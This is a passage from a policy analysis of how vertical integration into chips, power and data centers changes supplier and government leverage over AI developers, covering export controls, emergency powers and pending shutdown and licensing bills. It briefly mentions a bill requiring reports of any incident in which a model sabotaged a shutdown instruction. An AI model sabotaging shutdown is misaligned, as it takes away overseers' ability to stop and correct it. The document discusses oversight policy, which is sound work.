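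Some companies have a small, unplanned stockpile because they receive chips before they can install them. If Google had installed the roughly 31 percent of its fleet that was idle at the end of 2025, its working capacity would have risen by 45 percent, equal to almost five months of growth at the 2.6-fold rate. Companies that are short of power or buildings are therefore better protected against a chip cutoff than companies that install chips as soon as they arrive.

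Chipmakers hold stocks too. NVIDIA's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* reports $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. This would last at most ten weeks at the rate of the company's October quarter, when it sold goods that had cost it about $27 billion, and some of it was probably unfinished. NVIDIA's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026) reports that by July the company's commitments had risen from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mostly to buy memory. Those orders are for future delivery, so they would help little if the memory makers stopped supplying. Nvidia's inventory would give its customers a few more weeks if TSMC stopped production, but it wouldn't help a customer that Nvidia refused to supply.

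### Spare parts, software and support

A shortage of parts would affect a private gas plant sooner than a data center. Each engine needs a minor service roughly every three months, so without oil, filters and spark plugs, the plant would have to start shutting engines down within months. A new plant would not need parts for large overhauls for about two and a half years. Spare engines and parts taken from failed engines would postpone the effect.

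Parts other than the accelerator also fail. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, storage drives caused 4.4 percent of interruptions, and network switches and cables caused 5.3 percent. Many of these parts are standard, so another company can supply them. A developer also needs spare servers to use while others are being repaired. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) estimates, using data from a university supercomputer, that a large system needs 5 to 20 percent extra capacity for this. Without new deliveries, the developer would have to take those spares from its working fleet.

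Software keeps running when its supplier stops supporting it, unless the supplier runs it remotely, as a cloud company does. The developer would first lose improvements to the software. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) say software can make Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, a gain of 15 to 25 percent a year. A developer with good engineers could achieve some of this without the supplier.

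Faults that only the maker can fix are harder to deal with. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that made some storage drives stop accepting new data. Newly released chips need the most help. When Lablup's partners first used the B200, an important programming tool didn't yet support the version of Nvidia's software that the chip needed, and some programs failed to compile. Losing support would therefore do more damage in the first months after a new chip arrives than later, when engineers understand the chip.

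### How integration changes the delays

A developer gains the most time by owning its computers. If Anthropic's cloud suppliers withdrew, Anthropic could lose most of its computing at once or after a notice period. If it owned the same chips and controlled the buildings, a supplier could stop only new deliveries, and Anthropic would still have more than 90 percent of its fleet after three years if it lost 3 percent of its chips a year.

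A private gas plant gains the developer much less time. The developer no longer depends on a utility that could disconnect it in seconds, but depends instead on a pipeline company that could stop the plant within hours. That threat weakens only if the site has a large fuel tank or can run entirely on either gas or grid power. A reactor connected directly to the data center would run for a year or more after its fuel supply was cut off, but a fault or a safety order could still stop it at any time.

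A developer that designs its own chip relies on a different supplier, but a supply cutoff would take about as long to be felt. If Broadcom stopped supplying Jalapeño chips, the ones OpenAI had installed would keep running, just as its GPUs would if Nvidia stopped selling to it. OpenAI would have an advantage in software, because its engineers wrote much of what the Jalapeño runs. But failed Jalapeños would be harder to replace than failed GPUs, because a company that Nvidia refused to supply could still try to buy used GPUs or rent some from another owner, while nobody but OpenAI has any Jalapeños.

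A chip factory would make xAI depend on some new supplies whose loss would be felt quickly. Terafab would use gases and chemicals continuously, so if a supplier refused to deliver, the factory could run out and stop production within days or weeks. xAI's data centers would be affected only months later, after the last finished chips had arrived.

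## What governments can still compel

In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic announced the same day that it would disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

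A government can give orders directly to an AI developer, forbid every supplier in its territory to help, and prosecute anyone who disobeys. A supplier can withhold only what it sells, and the developer can look for the same thing elsewhere. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the department's letter to Anthropic threatened prosecution. Under American export law, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The department didn't touch Anthropic's chips, power or buildings. Owning a chip design or a gas plant doesn't protect a developer from such an order, because the order doesn't pass through the supply chain.

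The restrictions lasted 18 days. Commerce lifted them on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). During that time, Anthropic's other models kept running, and the order, as Anthropic described it, did not stop the company's American staff from training new ones.

### Which government controls which step

| Government | What it can reach | How it has used this power |
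|---|---|---|
| United States | AI developers, chip designers, design software, Micron's memory | Blocked sales of chip design software to China for about five weeks in 2025 |
| Netherlands | ASML's EUV machines | Has kept all EUV machines out of China |
| Taiwan | TSMC's factories in Taiwan | Announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in 2025, then suspended them within days |
| South Korea | HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix | Requires approval for exports of key memory technology |

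If the Dutch government ordered ASML to stop shipping its lithography machines, the order would affect American AI developers only slowly, through the chipmakers that buy the machines. The United States could also block those shipments, because ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego.

The Netherlands also has emergency powers over companies on its territory, but using them risks retaliation from countries that control other parts of the supply chain. In September 2025 it used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, car makers around the world ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

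Taiwan and South Korea could do more damage sooner, since TSMC makes almost all the leading accelerators and Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the memory they use. But both countries rely on American military protection, and American export rules partly determine which tools the two Korean companies can install in their Chinese factories. It's hard to imagine either country cutting off an American AI company unless the US government wanted it to.

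Foreign governments can also restrict a developer's sales. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. Vertical integration doesn't weaken this leverage, which applies only to the developer's European business.

### How American rules reach a factory in Taiwan

American export law covers some goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rules, a chip made abroad can need an American license if the factory used American technology, software or equipment to make it and the chip is going to a country or company that the rules name. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so whether a chip needs a license usually depends on its destination.

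In 2020 the United States restricted sales of foreign-made chips to Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September, even though Huawei was its second-largest customer. In December 2024 the United States placed similar restrictions on sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, including memory made in South Korea.

These rules don't restrain an American developer at home. A Jalapeño that TSMC ships from Taiwan to an OpenAI data center in Texas is made with American tools, but the United States isn't a restricted destination and OpenAI isn't a restricted buyer. The rules would matter to OpenAI only if it wanted to put the chips in certain other countries.

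In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law inside the United States. Lawfare explains that under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without the usual public comment. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June action the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

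It is unclear whether the order was legal. According to Just Security, the government published neither the order nor its legal basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out a problem with the deemed-export theory, which requires the company to "release" technology to someone. Claude's users receive its answers, and Commerce has said that the mere possibility of access isn't a release, but the letter applied to the models themselves. Commerce might have avoided this problem by adding the models to its list of controlled items.

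The doubts made little practical difference in June, because Anthropic complied within hours and a court would probably have taken weeks or months to decide. A government can therefore stop a company for a while even with a weak legal case, as long as the company fears prosecution more than lost sales.

The order also affected many more people than it targeted. As R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains, AI companies don't ask users for their nationality when they register, and users can disguise their location. Anthropic therefore had no quick way to exclude only foreigners.

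### Emergency powers inside the United States

Congress has given the president several emergency powers that could affect an AI developer's supplies, but it wrote none of them to stop a dangerous model.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company accept a contract needed for national defense and fill it before other orders. The president can also direct how companies distribute scarce materials. In 2020 Donald Trump used the act to make General Motors build ventilators. A president could also use it to put the military, or a favored AI developer, ahead of other customers for Micron's memory or for wafers from TSMC's Arizona factories. The act doesn't bind factories in Taiwan or South Korea, so it would become more powerful as more chipmaking moved to the United States. Congress has to renew most of it periodically.

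The Defense Production Act is better suited to making a company do more than to making it stop. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic loosen its restrictions on Claude, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* describes the dispute). The Pentagon instead labeled the company a "supply chain risk", a step that Lawfare considers legally dubious.

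Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order power plants to run and deliver electricity during an emergency. The Energy Department has used this authority since 2025 to keep old coal plants open. During a winter storm in January 2026, it also let grid operators call on data centers' backup generators. Such an order would achieve nothing at an off-grid plant, which has no line to carry its power to the grid. Many developers plan to connect their private plants to the grid, which would make such orders effective.

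Gas supplies are more exposed to government orders. If the president declares a natural gas emergency, a 1978 law allows the government to direct gas to homes, small businesses and uses that protect life and health. A private power plant for AI would rank below all of these, and most such plants have little or no stored fuel. But the president can use this law only in a real gas shortage, so the government could not use it to cut power to a dangerous model when gas is plentiful.

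The broadest power is in the Communications Act, which lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" in a war or under the threat of one. A large data center might qualify, although no court has ruled on this. To stop a training run in peacetime, a president would have to stretch some law at least as far as Commerce did in June.

### The bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want to give the government clearer authority. None of their bills had become law by early December 2026.

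| Bill | Who would check the models | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce could block a release and issue emergency halt orders |
| MONITOR Act, Senate | Independent organizations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, House, revised in November | Independent organizations | The government could block dangerous models |
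| AI Kill Switch Act, House, July | Developers, which would report incidents | Homeland Security could order a shutdown |

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three bills. Evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, because a developer could do dangerous research with a model it never released. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, describe the draft as a minimum that states can exceed (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

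It is also the only one of the three that could limit what goes into a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, could require companies to accept limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the most obvious input. A limit on it would apply to developers wherever their chips came from, so it would restrain Google with its TPUs and OpenAI with its GPUs equally.

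The draft's weakness is timing. The Commerce Department would gain the power to issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing at its recent pace, it would increase more than fourfold in that time.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, think its licensing system would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. They also write that the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, though the revised version recognizes a new category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. California is considering emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs. None of the three main federal bills would override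 stronger state laws, whereas a Senate draft in September would have replaced state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would require developers to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut a model down completely. They would also have to report certain incidents within 15 days, including any in which a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction.

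Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* puts the fine for defying a shutdown order at up to $20 million a day. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine would be about 11 percent of its revenue. A developer might choose to pay that for a few weeks. The threat of prosecution probably did more to make Anthropic comply in June than that fine would have.

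### Counting chips that nobody sells

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that governments use computing power to see who is building advanced AI, steer resources toward beneficial projects, and enforce rules. It also warns that doing this carelessly could invade privacy and concentrate power. Governments could track who has the chips by keeping a register of sales. This works well for Nvidia's GPUs, but it would miss most of Google's TPUs, which Google installs in its own data centers instead of selling.

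Outsiders know much less about Google's fleet of AI chips than a government would need to know. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of Google's TPUs at the end of 2025 is larger than all the computing power Anthropic was using at the time.

Other companies still have records of these chips. TSMC knows how many wafers it processed, and the memory makers know how many HBM stacks they delivered. US customs also records the finished chips when they arrive from Asia, though its categories may be too broad to separate a TPU from other processors. With Terafab, most of these records might never be created. A chip that SpaceX made, packaged and installed in Texas would never cross a border and might never change owners. The government would have to inspect the factory or estimate its output from the machines and wafers it bought.

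A better solution is to make companies report the computers they have, however they got them. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did this, using the information-gathering power in the Defense Production Act. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s, had to report its location. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for reporting a model. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

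Private power makes large projects easier to find. VoltaGrid's permit for OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus gives the number and capacity of its engines, which anyone can use to estimate how many computers the site could support. Satellite images can show the engines and the cooling equipment. The owner also can't move the campus abroad to avoid a government demand. However, neither a permit nor a photograph shows which chips are inside or whether they are training a new model.

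*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argued that governments could have cloud companies keep records on their largest customers, verify what they do and help enforce the rules. Oracle could do this with OpenAI, its customer. Google and xAI run their own data centers, so no separate company can report on them or cut them off. In-house chips create a similar problem for proposals to build controls into hardware. Nvidia could build controls into its GPUs that customers can't disable, but a developer that designs its own chips would also design the controls meant to restrict it.

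Laws based on the computing used for training avoid some of these problems, since the total doesn't depend on who made the chips. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the July version of the FRONTIER Act used 10^26 operations as one of its thresholds, alongside revenue and spending. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover models whose training used over $100 million of computing at American cloud prices, if they earned at least $500 million a year. Cloud prices are a sensible measure because a developer with cheap in-house chips couldn't escape the law by reporting a low cost.

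Both kinds of threshold become less accurate over time. If chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate, after three years $100 million would buy more than three times as much computing. Homeland Security would update the definitions every year, which could correct this. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), makes the more basic objection that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. If better algorithms let companies train dangerous models with less computing, regulators would need to lower the threshold. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a power to raise it.

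### Is the home government willing to act?

Integration could give the US government more control over American developers and other governments less. If Terafab worked, xAI would need less from TSMC, so an order from Taiwan's government would matter less to it. The chip factory, data center and power plant would all be in the United States, where officials can inspect them and courts can enforce orders. US officials would also have fewer companies to deal with. This is an improvement for anyone who trusts Washington to restrain a dangerous project, but other countries would have less say over a technology that could harm them too.

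This control works only if the government is willing to use it, and a developer may become too important to restrain. The five largest spenders have committed $3 trillion, equal to about a tenth of the country's annual output, although they will spread it over many years. Stopping one of them could hurt investors, construction workers and the military.

Trump's meeting with technology companies at the White House on March 4, 2026 shows how closely his interests and theirs can align. Seven companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to build, bring or buy the new power their data centers need, to pay for it whether or not they use it, and to cover the cost of grid upgrades. They also agreed to make backup generators available when the grid is short of power. The pledge has no penalties for companies that break it.

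The government was therefore encouraging AI companies to integrate into power, mainly to protect households from higher bills. That gives officials a reason to want private plants finished quickly, which is consistent with the Justice Department's attempt to end the lawsuit over xAI's turbines. The pledge is weak evidence that the companies control the government, because they were accepting a public demand from the president. The demand was also cheap to accept, since power costs them far less than chips.

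The government's stated policy has also been a poor guide to its actions. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that expressly rejected mandatory licensing of AI models and gave the government early access to some of them for 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026)). Ten days later Commerce imposed a license requirement on two of Anthropic's models. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the vice president still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The companies have since agreed, under an accord that doesn't have the force of law, to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,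 Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX among those that also set January dates under the accord for control standards and board reviews.

Anthropic's size didn't protect it in June, when the government forced it to withdraw a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, apparently because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic had refused some of the military's demands, while xAI, whose model the military was using, got the government's help in court. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that a developer's relationship with the administration matters more than its size or how much of its supply chain it owns.

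If so, the government's leverage may be strong but do little for safety, because officials could use it against companies they dislike and spare those that take the greatest risks. A law like the SAFE AI Act would reduce this problem by setting standards for every developer, although the commerce secretary would still decide when to block a model. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

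The politics could also change soon. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and a poll for Transformer, the publication that Hashim edits, found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down.

Competition between developers makes it easier for the government to act. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 under the government's order, customers could switch to its older models or to another company's, so the order did the country fairly little harm. The government would have found it much harder to give that order if the military and most large businesses had depended on one developer that nobody could replace.
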